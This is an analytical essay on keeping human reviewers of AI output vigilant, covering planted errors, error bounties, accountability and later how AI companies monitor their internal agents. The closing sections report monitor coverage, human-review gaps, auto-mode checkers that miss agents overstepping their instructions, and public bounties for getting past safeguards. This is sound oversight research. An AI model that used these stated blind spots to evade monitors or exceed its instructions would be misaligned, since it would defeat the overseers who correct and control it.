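*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 20% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 46%. When it was right, both groups rated about 80% correctly. Frequent wrong suggestions were evidently not enough to put the radiologists on guard. The researchers were measuring reliance, not trying to reduce it.

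No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether planting errors in an AI system's outputs keeps its human reviewers alert. Hunter and colleagues have proposed such a trial, in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors, with feedback. An optional fourth group would see the errors without feedback.

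That trial could show whether a single embarrassing mistake makes people more careful for the next hour. It would be a weak test of the prevalence effect, because two extra errors in 75 questions hardly change how common errors seem. A better test would compare several planting rates over weeks of ordinary work, with random rechecks to count the natural errors that reviewers missed. Until someone runs such a test, the case for planting errors to raise alertness in AI review rests on studies using letters and baggage, and on a model. The case for planting errors to measure reviewers' performance is stronger, because an organisation can compare its own results on planted errors with those from rechecks.

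### Errors that look planted

Reviewers may learn to recognise signs that an error was planted instead of recognising the error itself. In airport baggage screening, where software projects images of threats into X-rays of bags, a projected bomb sometimes appears to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found such flaws in about one image in six. They showed 83 screeners 600 of an airport's projected images, along with many harmless ones. Poor alignment made threats easier to find, but impossible positions made no clear difference. The distortion was small, since without the alignment flaws the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

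Errors in text may be harder to disguise. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people read 50 contradictions that an AI system had written into scientific papers. They judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reviewer who learns that planted errors often don't fit the surrounding sentences could catch every one and still miss natural errors, which an AI system usually states as fluently as everything else. Swapping one number for another avoids this problem, and reusing errors the AI system made itself avoids most of it.

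Tests also overstate how well reviewers detect errors in everyday work if the reviewers suspect they are being tested. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, where they propose testing AI companies' reviewers with planted flaws. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the writing experiment mentioned earlier, participants judged AI outputs more accurately when the outputs contained errors than when they did not. One possible explanation is that people in a study expect to find something wrong. Running the programme continuously should weaken this effect, because people can't stay on guard for a test all year.

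Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error that were planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every reviewer missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A programme that planted only wrong statements would have missed this weakness. Human reviewers may share it, because a missing sentence leaves nothing on the page to check. The next batch of planted errors should therefore include natural errors that clients or rechecks have uncovered.

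### Trust, and tests that go wrong

People may resent an employer who tries to trick them. Hunter and colleagues warn that tests could cause anxiety and low morale, and lead staff to switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. Others might overreact and start rejecting good advice. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose after each test and beginning with a simple warning when somebody fails. The airport's screeners knew about the projected images, and telling reviewers that tests take place seems a sensible minimum. This does little to weaken the tests, because reviewers still don't know which items are planted.

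Retraining reviewers who miss planted errors may achieve less than employers expect. In 2022 Daniele Lain and colleagues published a 15-month study of simulated phishing among more than 14,000 employees of one company. The training page shown to people who fell for a fake email did not make employees more resistant, and may have made them more vulnerable. In 2025 Grant Ho and colleagues found that training cut the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points among about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Spotting a scam email differs from reviewing AI output, but these field trials are much larger than any on AI review. They suggest an organisation should look first at workload, tools and incentives when many reviewers miss planted errors.

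Catching a planted error can create false confidence. A baggage screener who learns that the gun on the X-ray was a projected image may assume that the bag is safe, and a reviewer may stop reading after finding the planted mistake. If the organisation planted the error in new work rather than in an old, verified output, the corrected version still needs a full review.

Finally, the intercept can fail. In April 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport responded correctly to what looked like an explosive on the X-ray screen. The software should have displayed the words "This is a test" after a short delay, but it did not (Schneier, 2006, *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*). Staff searched the bags on the belt and could not find the device. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, disrupting at least 120 flights (AviationPros, *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*).

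In AI review, the opposite failure is more likely, where the reviewer misses the planted error and the release system fails to block it. In the earlier illustration, the reviewer misses about 67 of the 100 errors planted in 1,000 drafts. If the block fails 1% of the time, fewer than one of these reaches a client on average, while the extra checking prevents 17 natural errors. But a bad software update could release all 67. The organisation should send a harmless tagged item through the system after every update, and keep a list of planted errors so that it can recall any that reach clients.

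## Paying reviewers and outsiders to find errors

A reviewer who misses a planted error and faces no consequences has little reason to look harder next time. Organisations can give reviewers a reason by paying people for the errors they find, or by making reviewers explain their decisions.

An organisation can pay error bounties to its own reviewers, as a bonus for errors they stop before release. It can also pay outsiders who report errors in published work, though by then the errors may have done some harm. Outsiders cannot help with confidential work, such as a brief written for one client. Making reviewers justify their decisions is cheaper because it involves no reward, but it works differently and the evidence on it is separate.

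### A bounty for the financial briefs

Whoever runs a bounty must first decide what counts as an error. For the analyst's briefs, it could be any statement that contradicts a company's filing and might change a client's decision. That leaves out matters of style and questions on which two good analysts could disagree. The price should depend on the harm the error would do, as in this invented list:

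| Severity | Example | Reward, in minutes of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Net income for the year to date instead of the quarter | 200 |
| Moderate | Operating margin of 12.4% instead of 12.1% | 60 |
| Trivial | A misspelt name | None |

PermaDAO's *Content Debug Program* pays people as much for reporting a typo in the online community's articles as for reporting an incorrect description. Typos are much easier to find, so paying the same for both will mostly produce reports of typos.

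The reviewer's report should give the wrong figure, the right one and the page of the filing, so that a judge can check it in a minute or two. The judge should not share in the reviewer's bounties or belong to the team that runs the AI system, since that team would like to see few errors. A reviewer who disagrees with the verdict can appeal to a second judge, who decides without seeing the first verdict. The organisation should set deadlines for reporting an error, judging it and paying the bounty. PermaDAO accepts reports for 30 days after publication. The psychologist Ruben Arslan, who pays people to find mistakes in his own research, sets a two-month deadline for payment (Arslan, in *Bug Bounty Program*).

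The usual rule for duplicates is to pay only the first person who reports an error, but many errors can share one cause. Suppose the AI system confuses quarterly and year-to-date income in 30 of every 1,000 briefs. A reviewer who caught all 30 would earn 100 hours' pay, and would lose that income by telling the developers about the pattern. If the organisation pays for at most three errors with the same cause, and adds 20 hours' pay for identifying that cause, the reviewer earns more by reporting it.

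### What a bounty does to checking time

Adding a bounty worth b minutes of pay to Lijo's model raises the reviewer's gain from finding an error from c − R to c − R + b. The error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile then falls to

q† = κ/(c − R + b).

The reviewer from the first section bears only 60 of the 600 minutes that an escaped error costs, with κ = 5 and R = 10. At an error rate of 5%, bounties of different sizes would have these effects:

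| Bounty | q† | Best checking time | Detection rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Organisation's cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 min | 0% | 50 | 30.0 min |
| 100 min | 3.3% | 2.0 min | 33% | 33 | 23.9 min |
| 200 min | 2% | 4.6 min | 60% | 20 | 22.9 min |
| 540 min | 0.85% | 8.9 min | 83% | 8.5 | 36.8 min |

The last column is the sum of the reviewer's time, repairs, bounties and the full 600 minutes for each escaped error. A bounty of 540 minutes makes this reviewer check for as long as would be best for everyone, but it costs the organisation more than letting the reviewer approve everything unread. The organisation's total cost is lowest with a bounty of about 158 minutes. It could offset a larger bounty by lowering fixed pay, since bounties are income for the reviewer, but more of that income would then depend on luck.

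The bounty also has to rise as the AI system improves. A bounty of 200 minutes' pay stops working once the error rate falls below 2%. At an error rate of 1%, this reviewer would need more than 450 minutes' pay per error to start checking, and at 0.5%, more than 950.

Paying reviewers to find errors is a poor way to correct over-trust. A reviewer who bears the full loss from errors but believes that only 0.5% of drafts are wrong would start checking only for a bounty worth more than 410 minutes. Telling that reviewer the true error rate would be much cheaper.

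These figures are all illustrative. If people tend to check either everything or nothing, as Lijo's AI reviewer did, a small bounty could have no effect and a slightly larger bounty could have a large one.

### Making the pay less erratic

The analyst approves about 20 briefs a month. If 5% of briefs contain an error and the analyst catches 60% of those errors, the analyst finds 0.6 errors in an average month, and none in 54% of months. Over a year of 250 briefs, equally careful analysts could easily find anywhere from three to 13 errors. Their bounties would then differ fourfold through luck alone, and a manager who ranked their skill by these totals would be wrong.

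Paying for planted errors makes the analyst's income steadier. If the organisation plants errors in a further 10% of briefs, the analyst has three times as many errors to find, and a bounty of 67 minutes' pay gives the same incentive as 200 minutes' pay did before. The average payment is still two hours' pay a month, but the chance of a month with no payment falls to 15%. The organisation also knows the right answer to every planted error, so it doesn't need a judge for claims about them.

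This calculation assumes that an analyst who misses a planted error loses only the bounty. An analyst who learns to recognise planted errors could collect the money for those and ignore the rest.

### Having to explain a decision

*Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, distinguishes accountability from responsibility. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision, while responsibility is closer to the duty to complete a task. A reviewer who is never asked about their approvals is responsible for them but hardly accountable. People may also feel less responsible for a result when they share the task with a machine, as they can when they share it with colleagues.

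The best-known experiments used flight simulators. Skitka describes one in *Automation* in which 80 students responded to events during simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid that announced the events. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the researchers had told them that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They seem to have relied on it because checking took attention away from their other tasks.

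Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested accountability in a study published in 2000. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. For *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were held accountable.

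The effect did not carry over to professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that both students and pilots who felt this way made fewer errors. But the feeling may not have caused the care, because careful people may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Imposing accountability may have added little because pilots already answer for their flights every day. The same might be true of professional reviewers.

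Research on other kinds of judgment is just as mixed. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that accountability had no effect on moral judgments, and cites a meta-analysis in which its effect on performance ratings depended on who held the rater to account and how. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, summarises a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which suggests that accountability is most likely to help when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and don't know what their audience thinks. Otherwise they can prepare excuses afterwards or say what the audience wants to hear.

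An organisation could follow that advice by telling reviewers that it will ask them to explain one decision in 20, chosen at random from both approvals and rejections. At ten minutes each, the explanations would take a reviewer about eight hours per 1,000 drafts, whereas the 200-minute bounty would cost 100 hours' pay. But the incentive may be much weaker, because reviewers would be asked about only one missed error in 20. Even if every interview exposed the error, the embarrassment would have to be as unwelcome as losing 67 hours' pay to match the bounty.

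### Paying people to find rare targets

Vidhya Navalpakkam, Christof Koch and Pietro Perona (2009) tested whether money can counteract the prevalence effect. They asked people to find a familiar object in cluttered pictures, and varied how often it appeared and how much people gained by finding it or lost by missing it. Larger rewards for finding the object when it was rare restored the detection rate.

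The researchers could predict this behaviour by assuming that people try to earn as much as possible. Such a person reports a target when the evidence favours it by a ratio of more than

[(1 − q)/q] × [cost of a false alarm / gain from a catch].

If q falls from 50% to 1%, the first term rises from 1 to 99, so the reward for a catch must be 99 times as large to keep the person equally willing to report. The reward works by making people more willing to object, so false alarms should rise along with detection.

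The closest experiment with AI is by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who had 731 people find their way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. In one of the five studies, people accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money. Easier explanations also reduced over-reliance, because checking the advice took less effort. Lijo's model would predict both results, since higher pay raises the gain from finding an error and easier explanations lower κ.

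A maze has a definite answer that anyone with enough patience can find, and the participants worked for only minutes. No published study appears to have paid people at work for each error they found in AI output and then counted the errors they missed. The case for paying reviewers rests on studies using mazes and pictures, and on a model. Nobody knows whether the effect would last or how many extra false alarms payment would cause.

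### What ERROR pays for mistakes in science

The ERROR programme at the University of Bern pays experts to find mistakes in influential scientific papers, starting with psychology. It began in February 2024 with 250,000 Swiss francs for four years, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR*, and planned to review 100 papers.

The programme chooses a paper for its importance and asks its authors for permission to review it. It then finds an investigator, who looks for errors in the code, the statistics and the citations (Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*). The authors can reply, and the programme decides how serious the errors are. Investigators earn at least $285 if they find nothing and more than $1,000 if they find significant errors, with a further $2,835 if the review leads to a recommendation to retract the paper (Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding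 errors in influential articles*). The programme also pays the authors, and pays them more if their work proves reliable.

Because the fee is guaranteed, investigators can afford to spend days on a paper that turns out to be sound, and they have less reason to exaggerate a small mistake. A company could copy this by paying reviewers for their time and paying the bounty as an extra.

According to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, the programme's first review found errors, but the journal saw no need for a correction. In January 2025 ERROR announced that a review of a 2018 paper on police killings and regional racial bias had found a major error that affected a core conclusion. It recommended that the authors seek a correction. The bounty pays reviewers for finding errors, whether or not anyone corrects them.

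The programme had asked almost 60 teams of authors for permission to review their papers by the time its co-founder Malte Elson described it in Nature in 2024, but only 13 had agreed (Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers*). Authors who suspect a mistake in their work have good reason to refuse, so the papers under review may contain fewer errors than most. A company that lets each department choose whether to join its bounty would get a sample biased in the same way.

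The budget is 2,500 francs per paper, including administration, which is about the size of a single retraction bonus. The programme was set up partly to find out whether the reviews are worth the money. Elson, Hussey and colleagues, in *ERЯOR*, want the calculation to include the cost of leaving errors in the literature and of further grants built on flawed research. These costs are much harder to measure than investigators' fees. An employer can more easily trace the consequences of a wrong figure in a brief, so it should be able to tell sooner whether its reviews are worth paying for.

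### Bounties on AI systems

Twitter ran an early bounty for bias in AI in the summer of 2021. It released the code it had used to choose which part of a picture to show in a preview, and gave people about a week to demonstrate how the program could do harm. Prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500 and totalled $7,000. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won by generating artificial faces, altering them slightly, and showing that the program favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Other winners showed that it could crop out people with white hair and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic.

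Twitter had already found some bias in the program and had largely stopped using it, so the winners' discoveries came too late to protect many users. But the discoveries were varied and cost little. Twitter scored entries partly by the kind of harm and how many people it could affect, so judges could compare very different findings.

AI companies now use bounties mainly to test safeguards. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a system that blocked questions about chemical weapons. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of testing, and most participants earned nothing. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made its GPT-5 model answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. Google has a separate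 bounty for security flaws in its AI products.

Bug bounties seldom cover ordinary wrong answers. When OpenAI opened its general security bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of its models' responses. Anyone can get a chatbot to make a mistake within minutes, so a company that paid for each one would spend a lot and learn little. An open bounty suits errors that are rare, serious and easy to reproduce. Paying internal reviewers makes more sense for routine errors in a company's own work.

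### What happened when curl stopped paying

In 2019, the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, began paying for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, its founder, counts 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 per flaw. The share of reports that identified real flaws fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025, as people sent in convincing AI-written descriptions of flaws that did not exist (Stenberg).

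The curl project first asked people reporting bugs to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, that worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports, explaining that the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems (TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*).

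The number of reports fell at first, though the project had also moved to a different reporting site, which may have put some people off. In March the project moved back, still without rewards. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were right. Nearly all the reporters used AI, but the invented flaws had mostly gone.

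Ending the bounty probably doesn't explain most of that improvement. AI tools had become much better at finding real flaws, and people from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. The bounty alone can't explain the earlier flood either, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports in 2025 and saw no meaningful increase. The case shows most clearly that plenty of people will look for errors without payment, at least in famous software.

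The good reports then became a burden too. By May the project was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them. The maintainers refused all reports of security flaws throughout July, which Stenberg called possibly their best decision in a long while. The October release fixed 22 flaws. A researcher at Anthropic had found the most serious one with the company's own scanning tool.

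Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help judge them and check the repairs (Stenberg). Attackers can read those reports too, but the maintainers accepted this because they could no longer judge all the flaws themselves.

Google also cut back its open-source bounty, which paid from $100 to $31,337 for a flaw. In March 2026 it warned about a surge of AI-written reports, some describing imaginary bugs (Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On 1 October it stopped accepting most reports until 2027, because the vast majority of automated ones were invalid. It suggested that people apply instead to its programme that pays for repairs (Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). A repair takes more work to produce than a report,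 and the recipient can test it.

### Keeping out bad reports

A bounty attracts weak reports because a wrong guess wastes little of the reporter's time. If a report takes five minutes to write and a valid one earns 200 minutes' pay, a reporter gains on average by sending anything with more than a 2.5% chance of being right. A judge who spends 15 minutes on each report could then need ten hours to find one real error. If AI cuts the writing time to half a minute, reports with a 0.25% chance become worthwhile, and finding one real error could take 100 hours.

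Making people pay for invalid reports changes this. If writing a report takes t minutes and an invalid one costs the reporter f minutes' pay, reporting is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above

(t + f)/(b + f).

With b = 200 and f = 20, the minimum is 11% for a report that takes five minutes to write and 9% for one that takes half a minute. The charge therefore keeps out most guesses, even those that take little time to write. Stenberg rejected an entry fee for curl because international payments are troublesome and a fee would deter some honest reporters. An employer can collect the charge more easily by deducting it from a reviewer's earlier bounties, never from wages.

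A charge could also deter a reviewer from speaking up about an output that they think has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Reviewers should therefore be able to raise a doubt without claiming a bounty or risking a charge. The organisation also needs to track false alarms, because a bounty gives reviewers a reason to object whenever they are unsure. As with rejection quotas, the number of objections is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers work.

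Reporters may also exaggerate real problems. One group reported 45 AI-found problems to the curl project as security flaws. The maintainers confirmed five as security flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs (Stenberg). Paying more for severe problems increases the temptation to exaggerate. The judge should therefore set the severity, using published examples, and ignore the reporter's label.

An organisation that receives many valid AI-written reports should run the AI tools that produced them itself before it releases anything. It can then pay bounties only for errors that the tools miss.

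### Collusion and goodwill

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat's tail. Officials soon noticed live rats without tails, and found that people were breeding rats for the money. A bounty on AI errors creates a similar opportunity for anyone who can influence the system. A reviewer's colleague who writes the system's instructions could make them slightly ambiguous, tell the reviewer where to look for errors, and share the reward.

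People who configure the system should therefore not be able to claim bounties, and software should assign drafts to reviewers at random. Investigators can also look for pairs of colleagues whose drafts produce unusually many rewards. The people who judge error reports need oversight too. In 2022 HackerOne, the company that handled curl's bounty, dismissed an employee who had copied other people's reports and sent them to customers to collect the rewards.

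Payment can also damage the goodwill that makes people report errors without pay. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) gave students in Israel 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those who earned nothing extra for right answers got about 28 right, while those who earned a tiny sum for each got only 23. Students who earned ten times that sum got about 35 right. If reviewers respond similarly, they could find fewer errors with a token bounty than with none.

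Reviewers who compete for bounties may also stop telling each other what to look for. Splitting part of the reward among the team would give them a reason to share what they know, but it would weaken each person's incentive to find errors.

A small reward can still work when people value it as recognition. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has for decades sent $2.56 to the first person to report each error in his books, and many recipients have framed the cheque instead of cashing it. An invitation alone may not be enough. Before Arslan offered money, he put up an anonymous form for reporting errors in his research. It brought in one report, which led to a published correction.

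## What AI companies do and what the law requires

AI companies pay outsiders to attack their safeguards, but they mostly use other AI models to check their own AI agents. Inside these companies, agents write code, run experiments and analyse results, and people read a tiny part of this work. The companies have published some figures on how much of it people review, but very little on how well they review it.

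### How much people read

Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gathered the figures in November 2026. For Anthropic, they arrive at these weekly numbers of transcripts, the records of what an agent did:

| Stage | Transcripts a week |
|---|---|
| All agent work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform | 50 to 100 million |
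| Flagged by AI monitors as potentially harmful | About 100,000 |
| Read by people | About 50 |

Anthropic has not published the total. Pistillo and colleagues calculated it from the share of transcripts that the monitors flag, which a 2026 paper by the company's Anthropic Institute puts at one or two in every thousand. The figure of 50 comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. After the monitors flag transcripts, a second stage of software filters out false positives and passes the rest to researchers who specialise in controlling AI, according to a blog post on that report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most one in a million of the total.

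Pistillo and colleagues base their figure for OpenAI on the company's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. They read it as implying that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding runs for review, or one to ten in every 100,000. The two companies' shares are hard to compare, because the companies count different things and OpenAI's figure is several months older.

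Both figures cover only dedicated safety review. Engineers also see agents' work while doing their own. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists informal monitoring during ordinary use and the monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) among its safeguards. Human review has become a bottleneck at the company because there is so much code to read, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Some of that reading is probably shallow. Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning in an Anthropic document from February 2026 that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

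Reading one transcript in a million is not negligent in itself, because the monitors sort work into risk tiers and most of what agents do is harmless. But the Swedish breast-screening trial also used AI to decide how much attention each case got, and a person still read every scan. At the AI companies, nobody on the safety team reads a transcript that the monitors pass, so oversight depends on the monitors, the filter and the few people who read what remains.

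### Which techniques the companies use

Little of the practice that Pistillo and colleagues describe at the two companies resembles the techniques in the earlier sections.

| Technique | Practice at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Hidden recommendations | None described; reviewers get cases that AI has already flagged and, at Anthropic, summarised |
| Review caps | None described; 50 a week is the number that reviewers receive, not a stated limit |
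| Review minimums | None described |
| Planted errors | Used to test AI monitors, not people |
| Error bounties | Paid to outsiders who defeat safeguards, not to reviewers |

The first row matters most, because a reviewer who starts from an AI-written summary could be anchored by it. Showing the raw transcript first would be a simple form of judge-first review, although the reviewer would still know that a monitor had flagged it. Mixing in some unflagged transcripts would remove that clue. Anthropic says people do not routinely read unflagged customer traffic because of privacy and volume. But adding ten transcripts a week to a queue of 50 would be manageable, and privacy should be a smaller concern when the transcripts come from the company's own agents.

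The companies have also set a time limit that pushes reviewers to work faster, whereas a minimum review time would slow them down. At OpenAI, a person who receives an urgent alert is expected either to establish quickly that it is false or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. This is sensible when an agent may be doing damage, because a review that took all afternoon would come too late. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always happen within a week.

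A sudden rise in alerts could make these delays much longer. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, the backlog would take years to clear (100 weeks, or nearly two years). This is probably an overestimate, because reviewers handle 50 in a normal week and could work faster in an emergency. But they would then be rushing when a missed problem would do the most harm.

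### A test for the people at the end

Apollo has tested monitors for both Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures of varying severity into real records of agents' work and measuring how many the monitors missed. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

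Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work and measuring the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. They want a US government body to make this a reporting standard and independent assessors to check the companies' answers. Apollo already tests monitors for AI companies and could gain business from such a rule, but it has identified a real gap.

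The proposed miss rate covers the whole chain, and it is most useful when broken down by stage. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. The monitors flag 90, the filter passes on 72 of those, and the reviewers recognise 54. The miss rate is 46%, made up of ten flaws that the monitors missed, 18 that the filter discarded and 18 that the reviewers saw but did not recognise. Retraining the reviewers could therefore eliminate at most 18 of the 46 misses, and the other 28 flaws would still go undetected.

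This would not take a very large programme. By the formula for planted errors, the 72 flaws that reach people are just enough to estimate the reviewers' detection rate of 75% to within ten points. If five flaws reached the reviewers each week, alongside the usual 50 transcripts, the company would have that estimate in a little over three months.

Random rechecks cannot do the same job at this scale. If people read 50 randomly chosen transcripts and found no problems, up to 5.8% of all transcripts could still contain one. At 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, that is roughly three to six million. To show that fewer than one in a million transcripts contain a problem, people would have to read about three million and find none.

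Companies can also measure reviewers by looking back at errors found later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI companies have automated their research. One of these, "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", concerns the defects that people find in research work done by AI. The paper recommends that companies read it together with a measure of how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, since a rise in both would be a serious warning. It also notes that little is known about how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

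Retrospectives use natural errors, which no reviewer can recognise as a test. But they count only the errors that somebody eventually found, so a company that never looks for missed errors will appear to have excellent reviewers. Planted flaws have a known total but may not resemble natural ones, so a company could use each method to check the other. Chan and colleagues expect retrospectives to take more effort than any of their other measures of oversight, which may explain why companies have not published any retrospectives.

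People at the companies still have the final say on the largest decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing these people too, by having agents submit deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the decision-makers reject. The test would be awkward to run because senior staff decide few such questions in a year and would need to be told quickly that a proposal was fake. Five flawed proposals could be enough to identify a committee that approves everything, but too few to distinguish a good committee from an average one.

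### Approval prompts in coding agents

Most people who supervise AI agents are ordinary users, who do it by answering permission prompts. A coding agent shows a prompt before it runs a command or changes a file, which can happen dozens of times in a long session.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of these prompts, and gave this as a sign of approval fatigue. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, because the careful reviewer in the first section's table of 1,000 outputs also approved 92%. To tell attentive users from tired ones, Anthropic would need to know how many of the approved actions should have been refused.

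In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Many of them had apparently stopped approving each step and instead watched the work, intervening when something looked wrong. That may suit tasks whose mistakes are visible and easy to undo, but it gives poor protection against actions that do immediate damage.

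Anthropic's "auto mode", introduced in the same month as the 93% figure, replaces many of the prompts with a check by a second AI model. This model reviews each risky action before the agent carries it out, and either allows or blocks it. A blocked agent has to find another approach, and after repeated blocks it must ask the user. OpenAI added a similar automatic review to its coding agent, Codex, so that work can continue when no one is present. Both companies added these reviews because constant prompts slow the agent down and get users into the habit of clicking "approve" or turning the prompts off.

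In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The second figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be between 9% and 30%. At the published rates, if an agent took 1,000 actions and five were harmful, the check would block about four of the five harmful actions and about four harmless ones.

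A user who caught more than 83% of harmful actions would do better than auto mode, and a user who approved everything unread would do much worse. Nobody has published the rate for real users, so we can't say how much safety auto mode adds or takes away. It is clearly safer than having no prompts at all. It could also make human attention more effective, because half of the eight blocked actions would be harmful, compared with one in 200 if users were prompted for everything. Reviewing only those eight would largely remove the prevalence effect for them, but nobody would be checking for the harmful action that got through.

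OpenAI warns that its automatic review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", according to Pistillo and colleagues. Users can choose which kinds of action the review blocks, so the protection varies between users.

### Should routine approval go?

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, argues that companies should stop relying on people to approve what AI agents do. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) recounts his argument, which he made to The Register, a technology news site. Brandwine says that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them with hospital staff who respond to every alarm on their first day but stop responding after enough false ones.

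Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end" in place of approvals. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity and narrow permissions, automatic controls limit what it can do, and the logs record whom it acted for. If an agent writes a script that causes an outage, the person who set the agent to work is responsible, even though that person did not approve any of its actions.

Hembree points out that Amazon sells the services companies use to run such agents, and that human approval limits how many agents a customer can use. This is a reason to examine the argument more closely, but Brandwine's description of how reviewers' performance declines matches much of the evidence on approval fatigue and complacency. The case for replacing approval with accountability is weaker, because the experiments on accountability gave mixed results, and imposing it made no significant difference to professional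 pilots. A log that names the responsible person can help explain an outage, but it does not restore a deleted database. Narrow permissions do more, because they prevent the deletion whether or not anyone is paying attention.

Mitchell and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis, saying that "oversight degrades the overseer", but draw the opposite conclusion. They do not mention Brandwine in their August 2026 paper, but they answer several arguments for leaving things as they are or for giving up on human oversight.

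One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the middle of a plan with many steps. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust to them. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They think that these help, but that people must be alert and skilled to use them, and that long use of agents reduces both alertness and skill.

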